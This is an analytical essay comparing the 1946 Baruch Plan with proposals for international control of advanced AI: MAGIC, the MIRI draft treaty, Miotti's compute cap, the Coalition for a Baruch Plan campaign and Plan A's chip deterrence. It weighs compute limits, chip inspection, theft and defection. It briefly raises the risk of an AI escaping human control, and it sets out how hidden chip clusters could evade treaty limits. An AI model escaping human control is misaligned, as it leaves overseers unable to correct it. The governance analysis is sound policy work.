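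The international institutions include the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), which would carry out joint research, and a tribunal, which would rule on disputes. The people who build AI would therefore not also judge whether someone had broken the rules. GUARD would have less freedom than MAGIC. The plan aims to stop anyone from developing superintelligence during the first 20 years, presumably including the treaty's own researchers.

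Commenters on *A Narrow Path* raised problems that also apply to MAGIC. One thought the plan's main weakness was that governments cannot easily stop better algorithms by monitoring large data centres. Another suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to its AI, which might win over the industry. But a body that depended on sales would have a commercial reason to release its systems sooner, and a monopoly is largely meant to remove that pressure.

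### The proposals beside the Atomic Development Authority

MAGIC and the International Monopoly of Emery-Xu and colleagues differ from the Authority most in what they would own and where they would put their plants. The International Monopoly is only an outline, so the last column lists possibilities its proposers mention.

| | Atomic Development Authority | MAGIC | International Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
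| Ownership | Owns or leases uranium and thorium deposits; owns the dangerous plants | Has its own laboratory; other data centres stay with companies | Might control the supply chains for advanced chips |
| Operation | Runs the mines, the plutonium reactors and the uranium separation plants | Trains all models above the compute limit | Controls the resources that transformative AI requires |
| Licensing | Licenses safer work, such as small research reactors | Leaves smaller models to national rules | Might leave code and data analysis in many hands |
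| Enforcement | Looks for prohibited mines and plants; Baruch added penalties without a veto | Members block large training runs and withhold chips from violators | Tracks chips; may deter rivals by staying far ahead |
| Distribution of plants | Spreads plants and stockpiles among nations | Uses one neutral site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Might use a site that any major power could destroy |

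Emery-Xu and colleagues' proposal is closer to the 1946 plan on ownership than MAGIC is. The Authority's rules would have made a national uranium mine unlawful whatever its purpose. MAGIC would have a monopoly on large training runs, but companies would keep the chips needed to do them. Data centres would be legal, so someone would have to check that their owners kept each run below the limit and did not split one large run into several smaller ones. The 1946 consultants had wanted to avoid this kind of inspection. Hausenloy and colleagues could answer that counting computing operations is easier than guessing an operator's intentions. This is probably true for companies that rent out computers, but less so for a government that runs its own.

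Licensing also differs between the Baruch Plan and MAGIC. Because the Baruch Plan's Authority would have leased out the fuel, its own staff would have known a good deal about the riskier civilian plants. Under the two-threshold version of MAGIC, national regulators would supervise models between the thresholds, and other members would have to trust their reports.

The consultants wanted plants in many countries as insurance against a seizure. MAGIC puts its work in one place for secrecy, which makes the host country and the site's guards very important. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest putting a monopoly's computers somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if the body got out of control. Dispersed plants and vulnerable computers are both meant to keep a seizure from deciding the balance of power. But the Authority's approach would have left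 the other countries with working plants after a seizure, while a strike on the only laboratory would leave everyone with nothing except any copies of the AI that someone had already taken.

The proposal in *A Narrow Path* differs from Baruch's Authority mainly in having a tribunal. The Authority's staff would have both run the plants and looked for violations. A tribunal might make a finding of guilt more credible because it would not come from the developer, but, like Baruch's penalties, it could not force a great power to obey.

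MAGIC and *A Narrow Path* would both begin with national bans and build the international institutions later. Gromyko's draft convention also put the ban first, but it required the United States alone to destroy weapons it already had. A ban on AI systems that nobody has built yet takes away a hoped-for advantage, which may be easier to give up than existing weapons.

Only Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report directly, and they do not discuss Baruch's changes to it. Hausenloy and colleagues do not mention the atomic plans. Their precedents for a shared laboratory are CERN and ITER, an international fusion experiment in France, and from the atomic history of the 1940s they use only the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. They do cite *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which lists Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the Baruch Plan in its references. The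 summary of *A Narrow Path* does not mention the 1946 plans either, though the body it proposes is similar in design to the Atomic Development Authority.

### Theft, power and defection

Putting all advanced work in one body gives thieves a single target. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on strict security, and they accept that several laboratories with their own scientific direction might make faster progress but would be harder to protect. The Authority would have faced an easier problem, because a government that seized a reactor would have done so in plain view and then needed time to make a bomb. A thief can copy an AI model without leaving an obvious gap, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that far more people could run an advanced system than could train one. The thief could therefore skip training, which is the step that the ban controls. Defenders of a monopoly can reply that thieves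 already have several targets, at private companies that are probably less secure than MAGIC would be.

Security of this kind would not help much if the AI itself escaped human control. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory does not know either, and exempting it from the ban seems hard to justify. The MAGIC proposal addresses this by requiring the laboratory to stop when it cannot prove a system safe. If this rule were followed strictly, the monopoly would become a complete ban until such a proof existed. It therefore matters who judges the proof, since scientists who have spent years on a system may be too ready to accept that it is safe. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), which repeats the MAGIC proposal alongside a global limit on compute, leaves the decision to world leaders and AI experts. Miotti later called for a prohibition, in 2026.

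A monopoly also concentrates power. Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that the body might seize power for itself, or that one state might capture it and shut the others out. They reply that it might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as an international scientific agency with atomic knowledge would have had no bombers. This reply is not very convincing, because they also expect AI to be useful in cyberattacks, which don't require bombers, and think transformative AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

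A stronger proposal is to use technical "keys". Each major power would hold one, and no training run could start without all of them, which would in effect give each power a veto. Unlike the veto over punishment that Baruch opposed, this one would protect countries from a body that might act against them. But any holder could also use it to stop useful work or to extract concessions on other issues. The keys would not control how people used a system after it was trained, and researchers have yet to show that such keys are technically feasible.

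Member states might also leave and use what they had learned, which was one of Bostrom's reasons for doubting joint projects. MAGIC would bind its scientists with secrecy agreements and bans on similar work elsewhere. These might stop an individual from joining a company, but a government that wanted to defect could release its citizens from them. The restrictions on chips offer better protection, because a defector would need a large supply of them to use its knowledge. They would work less well against China if it could make enough advanced chips of its own, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is possible.

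Emery-Xu and colleagues identify a more general difficulty. States usually keep agreements partly because they expect retaliation if they cheat. With transformative AI, a state that cheated successfully once might become too strong to punish. They hope that a monopoly with the pooled resources of several major powers would be so far ahead that no defector could catch up. But a member that left with the monopoly's methods would have less catching up to do. Limiting access to a few trusted members would reduce this risk, but the other members would then depend on a laboratory whose work they could not see. If Bostrom is right about Stalin's reasons, the Soviet Union refused a similar dependence in 1946.

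## Campaigns for a treaty named after the Baruch Plan

Some campaigners invoke the Baruch Plan in public appeals, so they have to explain why a plan that failed is worth reviving. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI blames the plan's failure on the way countries negotiated in 1946, while ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, blames governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. A new negotiating procedure might solve the first problem but probably not the second.

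### The coalition and the body it wants

Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur who works on digital security, leads the coalition. His *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), which predates the coalition, likened Baruch to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had called for a global assembly on AI similar to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. In July 2024 Guerreschi published *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, which invited non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to join first and states later. The coalition formally launched on 18 December 2024.

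According to Guerreschi, the coalition consisted of ten NGOs and more than 40 advisers by early 2026. The advisers include a former chief cryptologist of the US National Security Agency and an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton. The NGOs include PauseAI, which confirmed its membership on its chat server (PauseAI's *CBPAI*), and a working group of the World Federalist Movement. The coalition lists no governments as members. In mid-2024 Guerreschi wrote that he had met several interested states, especially from Africa, and that a regional organisation with over 30 member states had formally expressed interest (*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*).

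In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, an application for funding, Guerreschi describes the powerful global organisation that the coalition wants. A safety agency would set and enforce worldwide standards, a public-benefit laboratory would develop safe AI, and an IT security agency would provide secure systems for governance. The laboratory's planned budget grew from a little over $15 billion in the mid-2024 proposal to several hundred billion dollars in the application, which dates from around the turn of 2025. Guerreschi also wants the treaty to prevent superintelligence and spread power and wealth more widely. He concedes that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that turned into an authoritarian dystopia.

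### Was the veto to blame?

Guerreschi's *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* blames the failure of 1946 on procedure, whereas historians mostly explain it by what Washington and Moscow wanted. Baruch's plan and Gromyko's counterproposal both faced the veto in the Security Council, a veto that Guerreschi thinks has also defeated every attempt to reform the United Nations since 1945. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) says that with "treaty-making as usual" failure "would be guaranteed".

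Guerreschi's remedy is an intergovernmental constituent assembly, a meeting of states that writes a founding charter and can adopt it without unanimous consent. As few as seven states from different parts of the world would first agree on the assembly's rules, then try to attract dozens more. These early members would receive temporary economic and political advantages. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, he suggests making the charter binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it. The United States and China could join at any time, perhaps with somewhat more power than the others. Votes would at first depend on population and GDP, partly because three billion people are illiterate or have no internet connection.

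The model is the process that produced the American constitution. Two states called a meeting at Annapolis in 1786, and three more attended. The Philadelphia convention followed a year later, and its constitution needed ratification by only nine of the thirteen states to take effect.

But the constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. When the ninth state ratified, Virginia and New York had not yet done so, and a union without them would have been much weaker. The states had at least just fought a war on the same side, and they already had a common congress. A treaty also binds only the countries that accept it, so an assembly on AI would have the same difficulty with holdouts, without either of these advantages.

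The events of 1946 also count against Guerreschi's diagnosis. The UNAEC approved a report based on Baruch's proposals without Soviet support, but the vote did not give anyone access to Soviet uranium mines. If the Security Council had also been able to decide by majority, the Atomic Development Authority might have formally existed, but the Soviet Union could still have stayed out and built its bomb. Dropping unanimity might even make a great power less willing to join, because leaders in Washington or Beijing could worry about being outvoted, as Bostrom suggests Stalin did.

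Weighted votes partly answer that worry. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, a body for deep-sea mining that did not weight its votes and failed to get the United States to join. Extra votes may well matter to a great power, but it is much less certain that they would be enough to persuade one to join when the technology could decide the military balance.

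Guerreschi's other answer is to treat each great power's approval as the goal of the process rather than its starting point. The early members would share the new laboratory and build a supply chain that eventually became independent. They would gain advanced AI for their industries and a stronger position in other negotiations. These are good reasons for a middle-sized country to join, but the United States and China already have their own advanced AI. Until its supply chain was independent, the group would also have to buy equipment from countries that might not want it to succeed.

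The assembly could still be useful if it had a charter ready when an accident changed the great powers' minds. But it does not make them join, and Guerreschi seems to agree. His list of likely causes of failure begins with a lack of support from the superpowers and other key states. He later wrote that even if 100 nations signed a perfect treaty, "it won't matter unless the US-China sign it as well".

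### The campaign to persuade Trump

In late 2025 the coalition shifted from trying to recruit a broad group of states to trying to persuade President Trump to lead a treaty together with Xi Jinping. Guerreschi reasons that Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, so only Trump's consent is missing. The change is hard to reconcile with his January 2025 warning against relying on the United States and China to define the treaty. He argued then that other states would refuse to obey such strict bans unless they had helped to write them. A treaty that the two powers started and an assembly completed might meet both concerns, but the two powers would have to let others rewrite their agreement.

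The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is aiming its campaign at about a dozen people who might influence Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman, Elon Musk and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It has written a 356-page memo with profiles of their interests and beliefs and advice on how to persuade each of them. Its appeal to Trump himself is partly to his vanity. Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born, and Guerreschi says Trump could succeed where Truman failed and leave a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes". The coalition has also looked to the Pope. Its draft programme for a symposium in Rome, *The ASI Race*, includes the question of whether the Vatican could help to lead a treaty.

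Nearly everything known about the campaign's progress comes from the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI itself. Its fundraising page lists more than 85 contacts from an American tour in October 2025, 23 of them officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The coalition published an open letter to Trump on 12 May 2026 and held a round table in Washington in September, which it then turned into private consultations. It says it has working channels to four of its twelve targets. Its figures are not always consistent. The fundraising page lists 18 meetings with people from the national security establishment on the tour, while Guerreschi elsewhere mentions eight national security contacts and four intelligence officials. The group is very small. It has spent about $7,500 a month and says its work has relied on $70,000 in donations and some 2,000 hours of unpaid labour.

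Readers of the forum LessWrong raised two objections when Guerreschi posted *Persuading Trump of a proper US China led AI treaty* there. One reader thought Trump's record of rejecting treaties suggested he would reject this one too, and that people who want faster AI had already paid for his policy. The coalition had argued that low approval ratings gave Trump a reason to seek a dramatic success. The reader compared this to expecting a gambler to start betting well because he was deep in debt. Guerreschi replied that trusted people could sway Trump by appealing to motives other than money, even bad ones such as vanity. Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but doubted that people who were "odd and not-well-connected" could persuade the powerful. Guerreschi answered that he had grown up among the very wealthy in Italy and pointed to the meetings on his tour. Those meetings show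 that he can get appointments, mostly with staff, but they are little evidence of whether anyone has changed Trump's mind.

Trump's public statements since then fit the first reader's view. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, so he does not oppose all talks with China, but a dialogue is much weaker than a body that could forbid American companies to build something.

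### ControlAI on sovereignty and SALT

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) presents the Baruch Plan as an alternative to decades of nuclear danger, including the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the 1995 launch of a Norwegian research rocket that Russian leaders briefly mistook for a missile. ControlAI argues that the plan failed because countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity, and that an AI agreement should therefore make this sacrifice easier and less damaging for politicians at home.

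ControlAI draws on the example of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969. The talks aimed much lower than Baruch had and did not reduce the arsenals. But each side could monitor the other by satellite and other remote means, so it relied less on inspectors in the other's territory. ControlAI credits the talks with slowing the arms race and preparing the way for later treaties that cut the number of weapons. For AI, it suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared code repositories or outside audits, and moving to a more ambitious plan once countries trust each other. An international organisation would also fund beneficial uses of AI, so that every member had a stake in the agreement.

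This diagnosis fits the record better than Guerreschi's. SALT itself needed the consent of both sides, which is the requirement Guerreschi wants to avoid.

ControlAI is less convincing when it calls the loss of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic". The Authority would have run mines and reactors inside the Soviet Union, and the United States would have given up its only atomic bombs. The comparison with SALT is also limited, because a satellite can count missile silos but cannot tell what kind of model a data centre is training. Shared code might build trust but also spread the methods that the designers of MAGIC wanted to keep secret. People who expect superintelligence soon do not think there is time for a gradual approach. By September 2026, Miotti (2026) was calling for an immediate ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

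The Cold War precedent may also appeal less in Beijing than in Washington. QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in which the columnist told a Chinese counterpart how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

An essay posted on LessWrong in June 2026 is more tentative than either campaign. It opens with scientists warning an American president about a new technology, and only then mentions that the year is 1946. Its author is fairly sympathetic to the Soviet refusal, since Moscow would have given up a great deal for a promise that the United States would disarm eventually, but is not sure which lessons from the episode matter most. One reader replied by citing Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on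 its territory in 1994 in return for assurances that did not protect it. The reader argued that the hard part is trust, which states can build only by taking steps they would not take if they were insincere. An early halt to American bomb production might have been such a step in 1946, but under Baruch's proposal production would stop only once the controls were working.

### Who else has used the name

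Guerreschi lists several well-known people outside his coalition who he says have called for or endorsed the model. The clearest case is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called the plan "an important avenue to explore" in a 2024 podcast. According to The Economist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested it in 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also suggested it in a podcast that December, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave the coalition its first $60,000. Bostrom's place on the list is doubtful, because he discussed the plan in *Superintelligence* without recommending it for AI.

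The warnings from AI companies in September 2026 prompted new press comparisons with the 1940s, often ones that weaken the campaigners' case. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* cites the Baruch Plan in arguing that international cooperation is a "highly unlikely solution". The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to consolidate an American lead, and the article says China has reacted to the recent calls for a slowdown in much the same way. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* is more sympathetic to international control and revisits the magazine's August 1945 editorial, which wanted an international body to take charge of the bomb. The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the plan "wasn't hopelessly far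 from working", a much more hopeful reading than Zaidi and Dafoe's.

Company leaders tend to cite parts of nuclear history other than the Baruch Plan. Altman often cites the IAEA, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared himself to the Manhattan Project physicist Leo Szilard, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language account of a *Foreign Affairs* article. The IAEA is an easier model for a company to accept because it inspects programmes without owning them.

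No government appears to have adopted the name. The nearest thing to an official on Guerreschi's list is Ian Hogarth of the UK's AI Safety Institute, for whom Guerreschi gives neither a date nor a quotation. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that world leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 called for pacing, coordination and help for countries with less capacity. The Trump administration has chosen a different atomic precedent. Its November 2025 executive order on using AI in science compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

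## Treaties that would gather and monitor the world's AI chips

Advocates of a pause in AI development need something that inspectors can find and count, and they usually choose chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Uranium and thorium played the same role for the American planners of 1946, who wanted an international body to own both materials because they thought inspectors could not police national programmes.

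Unlike the Baruch Plan, which called for ownership by an Atomic Development Authority, the main draft treaties would leave the chips with the companies and governments that have them now and send inspectors to check what the chips are doing. This is closer to the arrangement that the 1946 consultants examined and rejected, so the treaties' success depends heavily on whether chips are easier to inspect than reactors were.

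### What the MIRI agreement would forbid

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction. In November 2025 four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. They accept that neither government is worried enough to agree to this yet.

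The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model as a substitute for limiting what the model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Leading developers were already exceeding the upper limit in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that amount.

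A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those copies, but this limit might stop people from improving them much.

A developer planning a training run between the two main limits would have to show inspectors the code and data beforehand and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. The Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the treaty, could exempt uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

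### Which chips would have to be declared

The draft measures chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia model. Any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Machines connected at a high enough speed would count as one cluster, which would make it harder to evade the rule by splitting them between buildings.

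Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register every chip in them and finish consolidating the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was, with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it over the internet, as customers of cloud companies do. Inspectors would try to tell whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. One fairly crude method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. If inspectors couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

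An appendix describes how governments might find the clusters, starting with the largest. They would register those above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would look for heat and power lines, search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and pay people to hand over chips. The smallest covered clusters would take up to two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

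### Who inspects, and who could refuse

The Technical Body would coordinate inspections, but the United States and China would each also run their own verification and receive everything the Technical Body learned. An Executive Council above it would at first have only those two countries as members and would decide by consensus.

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a "challenge inspection". If the Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Baruch wanted no veto over punishment, but this draft would give the two countries most able to build superintelligence a veto at an earlier stage, before anyone had established a violation.

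The draft gets round this by letting each country act alone. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, these would be a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The country taking them would have to publish its reasons, stop when the threat was over and not keep any territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Countries that had never joined, or had left, could be targeted in the same way. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its large clusters or destroy them under supervision.

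This is more realistic than Baruch's scheme in one way, since it does not depend on a United Nations vote. But it also gives a government that wants to bomb a rival's data centres a legal argument for doing so. The promise not to retaliate is probably least reliable between the United States and China, where it would matter most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of milder pressure. North Korea left the NPT and kept building bombs despite sanctions.

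### Restrictions on research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any cap on compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three every year. If this continued, home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and the researchers think monitoring people's home computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train a model across scattered sites, and on better AI chips or ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and track where former AI researchers worked. American and Chinese auditors would be stationed in organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

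Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also estimate that 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret programme but might miss a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, as the commentary concedes.

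The MIRI draft would give no one an equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority's sole right to research atomic explosives. The Technical Body would learn about progress mainly by testing models that developers were still allowed to train, so it could fall behind a secret programme, much as the consultants feared inspectors would.

### The precedents MIRI names

Each article has a list of earlier agreements with similar terms. Scher and colleagues use these lists to show that governments have accepted such terms before, but warn that this doesn't prove the terms would work for AI. The preamble follows the NPT. Challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the exchange of site data comes from START I, the American–Soviet treaty of 1991 that cut long-range nuclear weapons. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch factory gates for thirteen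 years. The commentary cites the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for the use of force.

The commentary mentions neither the Baruch Plan nor the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but it cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting AI research. Congress passed the Act in the same summer as Baruch's speech. It made information about atomic weapons and fissionable material secret by default, including what private researchers discovered for themselves.

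The MIRI draft follows the preamble of the NPT and leaves out the Baruch Plan, but its treatment of the leading powers is closer to the Baruch Plan. It makes sense to look for precedents among treaties that countries actually signed, but the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the MIRI draft would bind the leading powers as tightly as everyone else. It would also end the American lead in AI, which MIRI lists as a drawback.

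### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit on undeclared chips and the limit on training depend on each other. The more chips someone can hide, the sooner they can finish a forbidden run:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. An H100's top speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. On either estimate, someone would have to hide the cluster for years to complete a training run that used less compute than DeepSeek-V3's.

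Now suppose researchers find algorithms ten times as efficient. A model of the same ability would take only 10²³ FLOP, and sixteen chips could train it in six months. To make training take five years again, the treaty would have to limit people to one or two undeclared chips. At a threefold improvement a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, but it could come faster. The MIRI commentary cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

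The times for larger clusters use the same formula, speed and utilisation. The last column shows when MIRI expects governments to have registered all clusters of each size.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time after a tenfold gain | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | 29 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 6 months | Year 2 |

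With the algorithms of 2025, governments would find each cluster before it could finish a forbidden training run, though only just in time under MIRI's own faster assumptions. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, governments would be too late in every row of the table.

The treaty would then rely on its research ban and on tighter limits. The head of the Technical Body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but keeping them lower for longer would require the Council's approval. Lower limits would not help much with small clusters, though. If the treaty allowed only eight undeclared chips, which Scher and colleagues think may become necessary, the six months would become a year, and inspectors would have to find even smaller groups of chips.

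Governments do not currently count chips well. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. If inspectors missed 1% of those chips, someone who gathered the missing ones could complete a forbidden run in four and a half days. However, the smugglers were evading American export rules, whereas a treaty would require the Chinese government to help find the chips, though its help would be worth little if it was hiding them itself.

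### A compute cap in 2023 and a prohibition in 2026

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP predates the MIRI draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban above that limit and safety regulation above 10²¹ FLOP, and presented the treaty as a template for governments. He had helped propose MAGIC, the single international laboratory, in the same year.

His treaty is much shorter than MIRI's and leaves most of the enforcement for later. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith about an agency to check the reports. They would also report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, so Baruch's objection to the veto applies fully.

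In one respect Miotti went further than MIRI later did, by proposing to ban the possession and use of models above the cap as well as their development. Taken literally, his ban would outlaw dozens of models that people already use, whereas Scher and colleagues would let people keep running them.

Miotti's proposed agency would also do research on powerful AI, and it could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The Atomic Development Authority would similarly have both done research and enforced the rules. But Miotti named the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another AI treaty proposal from 2023 as his models. His draft treaty's article on ending the AI arms race follows the NPT's article on nuclear disarmament quite closely.

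By September 2026, Miotti was demanding an immediate ban on superintelligence. Unlike a cap on compute, such a ban would not go out of date when algorithms improve. But inspectors can't tell from a half-trained model whether it will turn out to be superintelligent, so a government that adopted the ban would soon need a rule based on something measurable. Miotti's 2023 treaty combined a ban on superintelligence with a compute cap to make it enforceable.

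### Plan A and the threat to destroy chips

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments let the number of chips grow. Under what they call Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders, and all AI research would be public. *AI 2040* favors progress that comes mostly from more chips rather than better algorithms, partly because a secret project would then find it harder to keep up. In the scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world.

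Governments would be able to see how everyone used their compute. Each of the two powers could also destroy the other's chips, but would lose its own by doing so. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. It therefore borrows from Cold War deterrence, which developed after international control had failed.

In the online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping gives way. The critic doubts that any government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how such disputes would end. Radar can show that a country has launched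 missiles, but experts might disagree for months about whether an AI project is dangerous.

One of Plan A's authors replied that they would gladly adopt better rules if someone proposed them, and that even without rules the plan would improve on an unregulated race. This may be true, but it gives a government little reason to sign. The critic thinks the plan omits such rules because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. A majority vote would bring back the fear of being outvoted that Bostrom attributes to Stalin. MIRI's consensus rule would remove that fear but allow either side to block a decision.

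The critic's other main worry is surveillance. If most of the economy runs on AI and governments can read what passes through the chips, they can read nearly everything. The author replied that the alternatives to Plan A would be worse, and that the plan could still work if a much larger share of use were private. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their own treaty by arguing that a company with an obedient superintelligence would hold far more power than any inspector.

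Plan A and the MIRI draft disagree most sharply about open research. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers can publish freely, someone will eventually publish an algorithm so efficient that controls on large data centres no longer matter. This reader wanted strict secrecy, as with nuclear weapons, and wanted Chinese officials permanently stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. One of the authors added that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, much as atomic secrecy hampered debate in the 1940s.

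None of these plans would transfer the chips to an international owner.

| | Who has the chips | Who checks them | Link to atomic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Their present owners, in declared facilities | An international agency, with American and Chinese inspectors | Cites later nuclear treaties and the American secrecy law of 1946 |
| Miotti, 2023 | Their present owners | Governments report on themselves until an agency exists | Cites the NPT |
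| AI Futures Project | Companies in many countries | Governments, which can see all use | Adapts mutually assured destruction |

The MIRI commentary mentions options that would take more control from chip owners. Countries could put important chips in third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty. They could also install switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. Scher and colleagues left both out of their proposal because they wanted to keep deterrence to a minimum.

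### Where chips are unlike uranium

In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Uranium ore proved too common to control at the mines, but chips have to be manufactured, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Chips are also useful for only a few years, so any that escaped the first count would matter less over time. China's growing chip industry makes production harder to monitor, though Scher and colleagues still think it is feasible.

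Inspectors lose much of this advantage once the chips are in use. Uranium is radioactive, so instruments can detect it and measure how enriched it is. Chips emit no radiation, and the same chip can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. Advocates reply that inspectors can detect large data centres by their heat and electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need at least 7 megawatts. Small clusters are harder to detect this way, since sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

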